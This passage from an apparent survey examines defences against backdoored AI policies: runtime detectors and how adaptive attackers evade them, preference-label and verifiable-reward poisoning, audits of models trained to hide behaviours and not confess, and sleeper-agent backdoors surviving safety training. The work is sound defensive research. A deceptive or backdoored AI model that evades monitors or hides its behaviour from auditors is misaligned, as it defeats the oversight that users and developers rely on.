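| Two triggered steps, model trained on observations and actions | 1,341 | 3,085 |

In the abstract, the reported fall in return under attack is only 1.41%. This is the better model's average over both attacks and both policies, and it includes two of the four scores that were higher than the score without a trigger. In the worst case, the score fell by 12%.

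The better model was worse at predicting observations. For the first policy, its average error was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the other model. But when the policy acted on the better model's predictions, its actions differed from the correct ones by an average of only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for the other model. A defender who chose the model with the lower prediction error would have picked the wrong one.

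The results also show that prediction errors can accumulate quickly. On the second triggered step in a row, the model has to start from its own previous prediction, and this was enough to make the simpler model nearly useless for the first policy. Chen and colleagues did not test longer triggers, but suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.3 and existing errors grow by half at every step. The total error is 0.75 after two steps and 6.2 after six. If the threshold is 4, the filter will then reject even genuine observations because they are too far from its prediction. The agent could go on acting on predictions long after the trigger has gone.

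A prediction-based filter might catch some in-distribution triggers that projection misses. If a Breakout tile vanishes when the ball is nowhere near it, the new frame is inconsistent with the previous ones, even though it looks ordinary by itself. But a missing tile changes very few pixels, so the distance between the predicted and actual images might stay below the threshold. For image inputs, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the policy's actions on the predicted and actual observations, but their experiments cover only Hopper. A trigger already present in the first observation would also go undetected, because there are no earlier observations to predict from.

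Real surprises are a problem for this method too. If a person steps out in front of the delivery robot, the camera image will differ sharply from the prediction, and the filter may replace it with an image of an empty corridor. If the robot can stop safely, stopping would be a better response to a large mismatch than continuing to act on the predicted image.

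## Detecting triggered behaviour while the policy runs

A runtime detector monitors the policy and raises an alarm when something unusual happens, whereas a filter alters the policy's input on every step. The defender records some signal while the policy runs in a clean environment and sets a threshold that the signal rarely exceeds in normal operation. These detectors don't need an example of the trigger, but they respond to anything unfamiliar, such as a Christmas tree the first time one appears in the delivery robot's corridor.

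### Activity inside the network

After their missing tile got past the projection filter, Vyas and colleagues looked for a signal inside the policy's network. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every observation. Their detector needs access to these activations and works in three steps:

1. Record the activations over 10,000 episodes without a trigger.
2. For each neuron, find the range that contains most of its activations, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
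3. In use, count the neurons that are outside their ranges. If the count exceeds a limit, classify the episode as abnormal.

This takes only two comparisons per neuron at each step. With those percentiles, each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time on clean data. In a layer of 100 neurons, about four will be outside at each step, so the limit has to be above four.

The test used a grid world in which an agent walks to a goal through a gap in a wall of lava. Three extra lava squares appear in a different place each time. When they line up with the wall to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. The cross is an in-distribution trigger, like the missing tile. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and an untampered one both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes. The best version of the detector caught 92% of the triggered episodes and raised a false alarm in 3% of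 the clean ones.

That version was the best of those tried with nine pairs of percentiles and 80 limits, and comparing them requires triggered episodes. A defender without any could still use clean runs to set a 3% false-alarm rate, but wouldn't know what share of triggers the detector would catch. The figures also come from one backdoored agent in one environment. They count whole episodes, so they don't show whether the alarm came before the agent reached the lava.

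### How many alarms are false

Those rates give an F1 score of 0.94 if half of all episodes contain the trigger. Triggers should be much rarer in real use, so the table assumes one triggered episode in 10,000.

| Out of a million episodes | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 100 | 92 |
| Without the trigger | 999,900 | 29,997 |

There are about 326 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm has a 0.3% chance of being real. The F1 score drops to 0.006, although the detector is as good as before.

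If the delivery robot makes 300 trips a day, its operator gets nine false alarms a day and a real trigger about once a month, and so will have dismissed roughly 300 alarms by the time a real trigger appears. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns or train operators to ignore alerts.

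To get one false alarm for each true one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.009%. Showing that a detector is this good would take about 33,000 clean episodes without a false alarm. Adding a second detector with the same rates, and acting only when both raise an alarm, would reduce the ratio to about 11 false alarms for each true one and catch 85% of triggers. This assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, but the same Christmas tree might set off both.

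The one in 10,000 figure is also only an average. An attacker chooses when to show the trigger and may show it many times in one day. If the operator has confirmed one attack in a building, the next alarm there is much more likely to be real.

### Uncertainty about the agent's history

PolicyGuard, the monitor by Guo and Huang, does not need the policy's weights or activations. It uses only observations and actions, which it compares with clean runs by means of a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The variance is low near examples the model has already received and high far away from them. With a single example at distance $r$ and no noise, the variance is

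$$1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.22 at half of $\ell$, 0.63 at $\ell$ and 0.98 at twice $\ell$. PolicyGuard uses the variance as its alarm signal:

1. Run the policy in a clean environment and record 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.
2. Train a recurrent network, which has a memory, to summarise the history up to each step as a list of numbers. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the episode's final reward from these summaries.
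3. In use, take the real history up to the present step and attach the remaining steps of a recorded clean episode. Repeat this with other recorded episodes to make a set of "pseudo-trajectories".
4. Calculate the variance at the present step in each pseudo-trajectory, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

Step 3 is necessary because part of the model describes complete episodes, and the current episode is unfinished. If the delivery robot is on step 12 of a trip, PolicyGuard takes the later steps from earlier trips. Results were best with more than 64 pseudo-trajectories. Step 4 limits the effect of a badly matched ending. For example, if four endings give variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the score is 0.04.

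An exact Gaussian process would need operations proportional to the cube of the number of recorded steps, or about $6 \times 10^{19}$ for four million steps. PolicyGuard summarises the recordings with $M$ representative points, which reduces the number of operations at step $t$ to the order of $tM^2$. With 600 points, that is 72 million operations at step 200 for each pseudo-trajectory. PolicyGuard ran about 9% faster than SHINE, which also must wait for the episode to end.

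Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with triggers in the observations and four contests between simulated robots with triggers in the opponent's moves. Its average AUROC was 0.856 for the games and 0.859 for the contests, so a randomly chosen triggered step scored higher than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time. For hard-coded backdoors, on which the search methods had done no better than chance, the averages were 0.868 and 0.878. PolicyGuard can detect these because it monitors what the agent does, regardless of how the attacker stored the behaviour.

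PolicyGuard was not always the best method. STRIP, a detector from image classification that alters the input and measures how the predictions change, averaged 0.900 on learned observation triggers, but it needs the policy's action probabilities and fell to 0.482 on hard-coded backdoors. The normal steps in these tests seem to have come from untampered policies and the triggered steps from backdoored ones, so PolicyGuard may partly have been detecting differences between policies.

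The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. Against adversarial inception, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, while flagging about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms.

PolicyGuard proves that triggered steps have a higher expected score than normal ones. But the proof assumes that the triggered steps' summaries lie farther from the clean data, which is the main thing a defender would want to establish.

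### Drift in action probabilities

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious steps in a row. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, combine this rule with a simpler signal, the probability that the policy gives to each action. From clean runs they calculate the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The drift score at step $t$ is

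$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to $\sigma_k$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the delivery robot's probability of taking corridor A averages 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A probability of 0.93 gives a score of 1. If the marker lowers the probability to 0.05, the score is 2,025.

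However, the score ignores the observation. In a building where the robot should take A on half its trips and B on the other half, the probability of A might be 0.95 at some forks and 0.05 at others. The average is then 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.45, so every fork scores 1, including one where the marker has made the robot go the wrong way.

BehaviorGuard flags a step if its score is higher than 95% of clean scores. After five flagged steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action, with probability one half, for as long as the run continues. If flags on clean steps were independent, a run of five would start about once every three million steps. Neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so the true rate is probably higher.

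The replacement action is the one taken most often at the same step in clean runs, regardless of the agent's current state. If most clean trips turn left at step 40, a robot may turn left at step 40 even if it is running late and hasn't reached the fork. Chen and colleagues' Plan2Cleanse also replaces actions while the policy runs, but first simulates the alternatives from the agent's current state.

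Despite this crude rule, the reported recovery is nearly complete. The table gives average scores for Atari games and win rates for the others. The last row shows results for a team of cooperating agents trained with QMIX.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
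| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Run-to-Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| QMIX team | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

In several games the agent scored higher with the trigger and the defence than with neither. This is surprising, because the defence replaces only some of the bad actions and takes the replacements from a fixed schedule. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the clean level to "regularization effects", but they don't test this explanation.

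Against an attack with ordinary-looking rewards, BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance, while SHINE recovered 72% and BIRD 64%. Calibrating BehaviorGuard took 19 minutes, and running 1,000 episodes took 16.2 minutes with it, compared with 13.8 without. In the same comparison, safe-subspace projection took 2.2 hours in total, far less than the several days that Vyas and colleagues reported.

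Yu and colleagues also use drift to judge a whole policy, arguing that a backdoor changes action probabilities even when the trigger is absent. In contests between simulated robots, where opponents make normal behaviour more variable, they added a measure of how abruptly the distribution of scores changes. This raised the share of triggered episodes the detector caught from 45–52% to 88–92%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A hard-coded backdoor would cause no drift before the trigger appears, because the original policy runs unchanged until then.

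### Robot policies on unfamiliar tasks

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often train these policies on recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but a backdoor poses the same problem. The robot will receive instructions that nobody tried when calibrating the detector, so the detector may mistake a new task for an attack.

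*TMT* (2026) presents a detector designed for this situation. It requires access to the policy's internal representations and trusted runs without a trigger, and it has two parts. The first checks the representation $X$ of the image and instruction as it enters the main network. A smaller network $f$ learns to output the negative of normal representations, so the two nearly cancel:

$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X) \rVert^2}{Nd}$$

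Here $N$ is the number of tokens (the pieces of the policy's input) and $d$ is the length of each token's representation. The network $f$ also receives a summary of the previous input. An unfamiliar representation leaves a larger remainder. The second part predicts how the representation changes from one layer of the policy to the next and scores the largest prediction errors. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The first part adds about 3.4 milliseconds each time the policy generates actions for the robot.

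The main test used ten simulated household tasks and three attacks. BadVLA uses a white patch to make the robot fail. GoBA uses a physical object to redirect the robot to a different goal. DropVLA combines a red dot with the word "carefully" in the instruction to make the robot open its gripper. In the table, "new tasks" means the researchers trained the detector on three tasks and tested it on the others. The delay is the average number of policy queries between the trigger and the alarm, counting only runs in which an alarm followed the trigger.

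| Attack | New tasks: detected / false alarms / delay | Familiar tasks: detected / false alarms / delay |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 0.6% / 0 | 100% / 1.6% / 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4% / 8.6% / 0.28 | 95.4% / 0.6% / 3.12 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% / 0% / 5.68 | 100% / 1.25% / 2.43 |

GoBA is hard to detect because each movement looks normal. The robot reaches for an object and carries it somewhere, but it is the wrong object. On new tasks, the first part of TMT caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs, and the second part made nearly all of the detections.

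The second part monitors a single pair of neighbouring layers, which TMT chooses only after using its own scores to confirm a first incident on a familiar task. The results for new tasks therefore apply to a defender whose robot has already encountered the trigger. Until then, the defender would have to rely on the first part, which almost never detected GoBA on new tasks. The paper also calls its comparison "post-hoc", so a fresh test might give lower figures.

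In a test on a real robot arm, the trigger was an eggplant. When asked to put a carrot in a pot, the triggered arm instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. TMT caught every triggered run on two new tasks without a false alarm, but so did RND, a general-purpose novelty detector that had caught only 0.6% of simulated GoBA runs. This test was evidently easier than the simulated one. It also had only 30 runs per task, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%.

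Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a different internal signal in *TrustVLA*. They found that the policy's uncertainty normally varies across an image but becomes nearly uniform when a trigger is present. Their detector masks small regions, covering up to about 6% of the image, until the signal returns to normal. It then paints over the region responsible, or switches to a fail-safe mode if it finds none. This reduced BadVLA's success rate from 100% to an average of 7%. In *TMT*'s tests on new tasks, TrustVLA's detection rate varied widely between attacks. It again caught every BadVLA run, but it caught only 0.4% of DropVLA runs, and 18% of GoBA runs while raising false alarms in 51% of clean ones.

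Once a defender can reproduce the trigger, *TMT* offers a way to retrain the policy without an untampered copy to learn from. The researchers call this purification. They run two simulations side by side, one with the trigger and one without, and use the suspect policy's action on the clean observation to control both. A copy of the policy then learns to give that action for both observations by minimising

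$$\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(o) - \pi(o) \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(\tilde{o}) - \pi(o) \rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the clean observation and $\tilde{o}$ the triggered one. The success rate with the trigger present rose from less than 1% to between 92% and 96% for the three attacks, and the rate without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. These preliminary results cover only the trigger used in the retraining, so a second backdoor could survive.

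### Attackers who know the detector

Of these methods, only PolicyGuard was tested against attackers who adapt to it. In the first test, the attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the Gaussian process's variance at its usual level, about 0.035. In two robot contests, the policy failed to learn this backdoor until the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the data, compared with the usual 20%. Above 40%, the attack began to work, but the agent won less often when the trigger was absent, and the variance rose well above normal.

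In the second test, the attacker designed an observation trigger to minimise the variance. Guo and Huang then refitted the detector to the new policy, and it still achieved an AUROC of 0.837 in Breakout. They suggest that even if a trigger looks normal, the actions it causes lead to abnormal states later. The results are encouraging, but the attacker optimised the trigger against the detector's earlier version and did not adapt again after the refit.

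Neither Vyas and colleagues nor *TMT* reports a test against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who controls training might be able to keep the network's activations within their normal ranges when the trigger appears. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who minimise drift to future work, but their five-step rule already fails to correct a backdoor that acts for four steps or fewer at a time. Fu and colleagues treat adaptive attackers as a boundary case in which their system should fail safe, with no guarantee of recovery.

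Public test sets cause a related problem, because developers can tune new detectors to the anomalies in them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing on kinds of anomaly that the developers have not used. Its results also show why a more elaborate signal should be tested against a simpler one. In its experiments, comparing each transition's likelihood with that of its reverse detected anomalies no better than the forward likelihood alone.

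### Responding to an alarm

The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) scores detectors of unfamiliar conditions on detection delay as well as accuracy. An agent's actions affect which states it reaches next, so the agent may already be in a worse position when a late alarm comes. PolicyGuard only detects triggered behaviour, so Guo and Huang suggest pairing it with safe default actions. They found that backdoored agents needed at least seven consecutive bad steps to fail in Atari games and ten in the robot contests, so they scored PolicyGuard on only the first four triggered steps, when there was still time to intervene.

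A ten-step margin is too short for a person to take over from a robot that makes ten decisions per second, because it lasts only one second. Handing over to a human suits slower systems, such as the network-defence agents in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024), which pass unfamiliar situations to security experts.

A single action can cause harm before an alarm is raised, as when a gripper opens and drops a knife. TMT's average delay for DropVLA on new tasks was more than five queries, each of which can produce several movements. BehaviorGuard cannot prevent the first harmful action because it waits for five flagged steps. PolicyGuard computes its score from only the history and the proposed action, so a system could hold each action back until the score is ready. A shield needs no alarm to block an action that breaks a known rule.

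Stopping is not always safe either. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a collision, and a drone that cuts its motors in the air will fall. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023; MPC is model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead) addresses this with recovery sets. A recovery set is a group of safe states that the system will never leave if it follows a given recovery policy, even when some of its measurements are unreliable. For a drone, the states in which it is on the ground with zero speed form such a set, and the recovery policy is to leave the motors off. A drone in flight has to reach the ground safely first, so its operator needs a landing procedure that works without the suspect measurements.

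An automatic stop also lets an attacker halt the delivery robot by putting a strange object in the corridor, even without knowing the trigger. Switching to a backup controller would keep the robot moving, but if the backup comes from the same supplier as the suspect policy, it may contain a backdoor too.

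## Language models trained with human preferences and verifiable rewards

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. When the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form commands. Another program runs the commands and adds the results to the text.

Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web (pretraining). They then train it to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Training with rewards usually comes next, and the rewards are based on either people's preferences or a program that checks answers.

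### Where the rewards come from

To collect preferences, a developer gives annotators a prompt with two responses and asks which is better. The usual model of their choices, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that each response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$ and that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, annotators choose the first 73% of the time. The developer fits a neural network, the reward model, to the recorded choices and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, called the reference policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

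Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without fitting a reward model. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The bracket measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

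In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier assigns a reward to each of the model's answers. It might compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same task, and each answer's score is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely.

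| Stage | What may come from outside | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text | Some of the documents |
| Starting from somebody else's model | All of the weights | Anything about the model |
| Preference training | Prompts, responses, annotators' choices, sometimes a finished reward model | Which response counts as better, and by how much |
| Verifiable rewards | Tasks, reference answers, the verifier, the software in which an agent works | What the model practises on and what earns a reward |

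Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that poisoned human feedback could plant a backdoor. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that flipped preference labels so that the trained model wrote unusually long responses when a trigger appeared. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO.

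Two papers extended this work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents algorithms for choosing which existing labels to flip so that DPO produces a target policy. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted by adding about 200 poisoned tasks to a training set without changing the verifier.

### A version of DPO that resists flipped labels

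Yang, Xu and Lai followed their attack with a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The paper assumes an attacker who can reverse at most $K$ labels in a fixed dataset but can't add or rewrite responses. The defender has the possibly altered data and an upper limit on $K$, but no labels known to be unaltered.

The theory covers log-linear policies. Each response has a list of features $\psi(y)$, and the policy gives it a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \psi(y)}$, where $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. Let $v = \psi(y_w) - \psi(y_l)$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the DPO loss for one comparison is

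$$g = \beta\,(\sigma(z) - 1)\,v$$

and flipping the label changes it to $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Suppose the only feature is politeness, scored from −1 to 1. An annotator prefers a polite reply (0.8) over a rude one (−0.8), so $v = 1.6$. With $\beta = 1$, the gradients are as follows.

| Point in training | $z$ | Gradient, honest label | Gradient, flipped label | Difference |
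|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.80 | +0.80 | 1.60 |
| After the policy has learned to prefer politeness | 2 | −0.19 | +1.41 | 1.60 |

At the start of training, the flipped label pushes the model towards rudeness as hard as the correct label pushes it towards politeness. Later, the correct label has little effect, while the flipped one would push about seven times as hard in the wrong direction. But the difference between the two pushes is always $\beta v$, so a defender can calculate in advance how much harm each label could do if it were false. This impact score, $s = \beta\lVert v \rVert$, stays the same when someone flips the label, because a flip only changes the sign of $v$.

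The fixed difference also limits the attacker. Yang and colleagues proved that if the gradients of the clean comparisons at the target policy sum to a vector of length $G$, the attacker must flip at least $G/(2\beta)$ labels to make DPO converge to that policy. With $G = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$, the attacker must flip at least 500 labels.

The defence, called Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest impact scores and averages the ordinary DPO loss over the rest. It does not identify which labels are false. Suppose the politeness comparison is one of ten, the other nine have $v = 0.2$, and the attacker can flip one label. The table gives the average gradient at the start of training.

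| Training data | All labels honest | After the most harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| All ten comparisons | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Nine, after trimming the largest | −0.10 | −0.08 |

One flip almost stops an undefended policy from learning politeness. The defence lets the policy keep learning, though more slowly than it would from the full clean data.

A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the $K$ with the highest scores less weight:

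$$w = e^{-(K+1-\text{rank})/\tau}$$

In the main experiments, $K$ was 48,000 and $\tau$ was 20,000. The comparison with the highest score therefore had a weight of 0.09, and the weights rose to nearly 1 at the cutoff.

Yang and colleagues proved that the trimmed gradient differs from the full clean gradient by at most

$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

for any set of up to $K$ flips, even if the attacker knows the defence. $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the highest impact score left after trimming, and $B$ is the error caused by discarding data. If the weights stay within a fixed region and the remaining comparisons cover every direction in which they move, this also limits how far the final policy can be from the one that clean training would produce.

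The guarantee doesn't establish that trimming is better than doing nothing, because the bound the defender calculates from impact scores alone is never smaller than the matching bound for ordinary DPO. For the ten comparisons, the bound is 0.20 with trimming and 0.16 without. The guarantee also fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, and setting $K$ very high discards useful data.

The main experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how far each policy is from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, measured as KL divergence, where zero means the two policies are identical.

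| Training method | Clean data | Random flips | Flips with the largest impact | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the reference | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
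| An older correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, an older method for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

(On clean data, the defender set $K$ to zero, so trimming removed nothing. Setting it to 48,000 would have cost 0.018.)

Trimming did best when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flips, along with many honest comparisons, and the result was worse than with no defence. Adding the penalty helped, but WDPO did slightly better. A defender who tested only with random flips would have chosen the correction for random errors, which was the best method in that test but the worst against the targeted attack.

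Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test. In smaller experiments with targeted flips of 5% of the labels, the versions with the penalty ended up farther from the clean policy than ordinary DPO on all three datasets. The policies were also far simpler than a working language model, with 384 learned weights on top of a fixed network that turned text into features. In a larger model, the effect of a flip changes during training, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The tests also measured average behaviour on ordinary prompts, which would reveal little about a hidden trigger.

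### Screening annotators, labels and reward models

The simplest way to screen annotators is to check how often they agree with others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two early RLHF projects, one that filtered annotators by agreement and Anthropic's 2022 project, which banned only a few people whose work was very poor. An agreement check can catch careless annotators, but an attacker who labels 1,000 comparisons and falsifies ten lowers their agreement rate by at most one percentage point.

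Consistency checks have a similar weakness, because an attacker can be consistent. They also change what the model learns even when there is no attacker. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data and found that the majority judgement of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They were concerned about people with no settled opinion, not about sabotage, but anyone who can choose the screening rule evidently has some control over the reward.

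Statistical tests on individual labels have done poorly against deliberate poisoning. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two detectors that use reward scores to find poisoned comparisons for image generators. The better one caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 100 poisoned, that detector would catch about nine and raise 495 false alarms. The other had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.670 against 0.657, but at the same false-alarm rate it caught only 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, no better than flagging pairs at random.

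A defender can also examine the reward model trained on the labels. Developers usually measure its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that corrupted labels did not visibly change accuracy but did change the margins, the differences between the two scores. For example, corruption might shrink a margin of 2 points in favour of the better response to 0.3. Accuracy would be the same, but the language model would gain much less reward by choosing the better response.

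Tests that compared the margins of several trained reward models detected corruption at every level tried, down to 10%. A test on a single model detected it at 20% and above. These tests need either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and most developers have neither. An attack that poisons 0.5% of the data is also far below both levels.

*SAFER* looks for the cause inside the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to, so a reviewer might find, for instance, that a feature for dangerous instructions raises the reward. *SAFER* uses features related to safety to find doubtful preference labels, which the developer can then correct or remove.

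DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, but a developer can calculate $z$ for each comparison and study the margins in the same way.

### Vetting tasks and graders

With verifiable rewards, the developer has to check the verifier, the tasks and reference answers, and any software the agent uses during training. The verifier is often a short program that a person can read, but the attack by Guo and colleagues succeeded even though the verifier had not been tampered with. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct answer, whatever the rest of the response contains.

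The developer therefore also needs to screen the tasks and have something other than the verifier judge the whole response. This is practical when the training set is small. Guo and colleagues used sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks, few enough for another model to review them all and for people to read any it flags.

Testing the trained model on ordinary prompts is a poor way to detect poisoning. One model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy in mathematics of 65.0% after training with the poisoned tasks and 64.7% without them. Its safety score on prompts without the trigger was also almost the same, at 33.2 with the poisoned tasks and 33.5 without them.

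### Auditing the finished model

An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour can question the model, make it complete unusual text, or examine its internal activity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared eight such techniques in a blind test on a model with a hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 not to admit to their behaviour.

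Another language model acted as the auditor. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if at least one guess was right. The table gives success rates across all 56 models.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts many texts for the suspect to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the suspect write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
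| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the openings of the suspect's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the suspect's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that needed the model's weights did worse than the best tools that didn't. On average, they helped only with models trained on documents and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For those models, their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which display internal activity, helped little with any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up useful evidence without improving the audit, because the auditor ignored the evidence or couldn't separate it from noise.

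The best tool's result also depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared for models that learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. A real attacker would choose the training method that is hardest to audit.

The benchmark is probably easier than searching for a backdoor. Some of its behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a backdoor may activate only after one exact phrase. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

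### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code until a trigger in the prompt made them write code with security flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in that study, supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training (searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against it) all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it were less likely to expose the backdoor. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study did not show that models become deceptive by themselves.

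Newer studies have tracked backdoors through the training that turns a model into an agent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored software-writing models with 3,000 SFT updates on clean data, then with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 triggered prompts.

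| Model size (parameters) | As supplied | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. The reason is probably the same as for fine-tuning in a clean environment, where the trigger never appears. When the trigger was placed early in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six prompts in 100 could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning improved ordinary performance and left the backdoor essentially unchanged.

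Defenders can't rely on the fall during SFT either. When the attacker had prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, 76% of triggered prompts still worked at the end of training.

One of these backdoors would have been easy to notice. The largest model solved 33.7% of the test problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A buyer who compared the backdoored model's score with the original's published score would have had good reason to reject it.

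Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor that did not lower scores on general tests. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All later training data were clean. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

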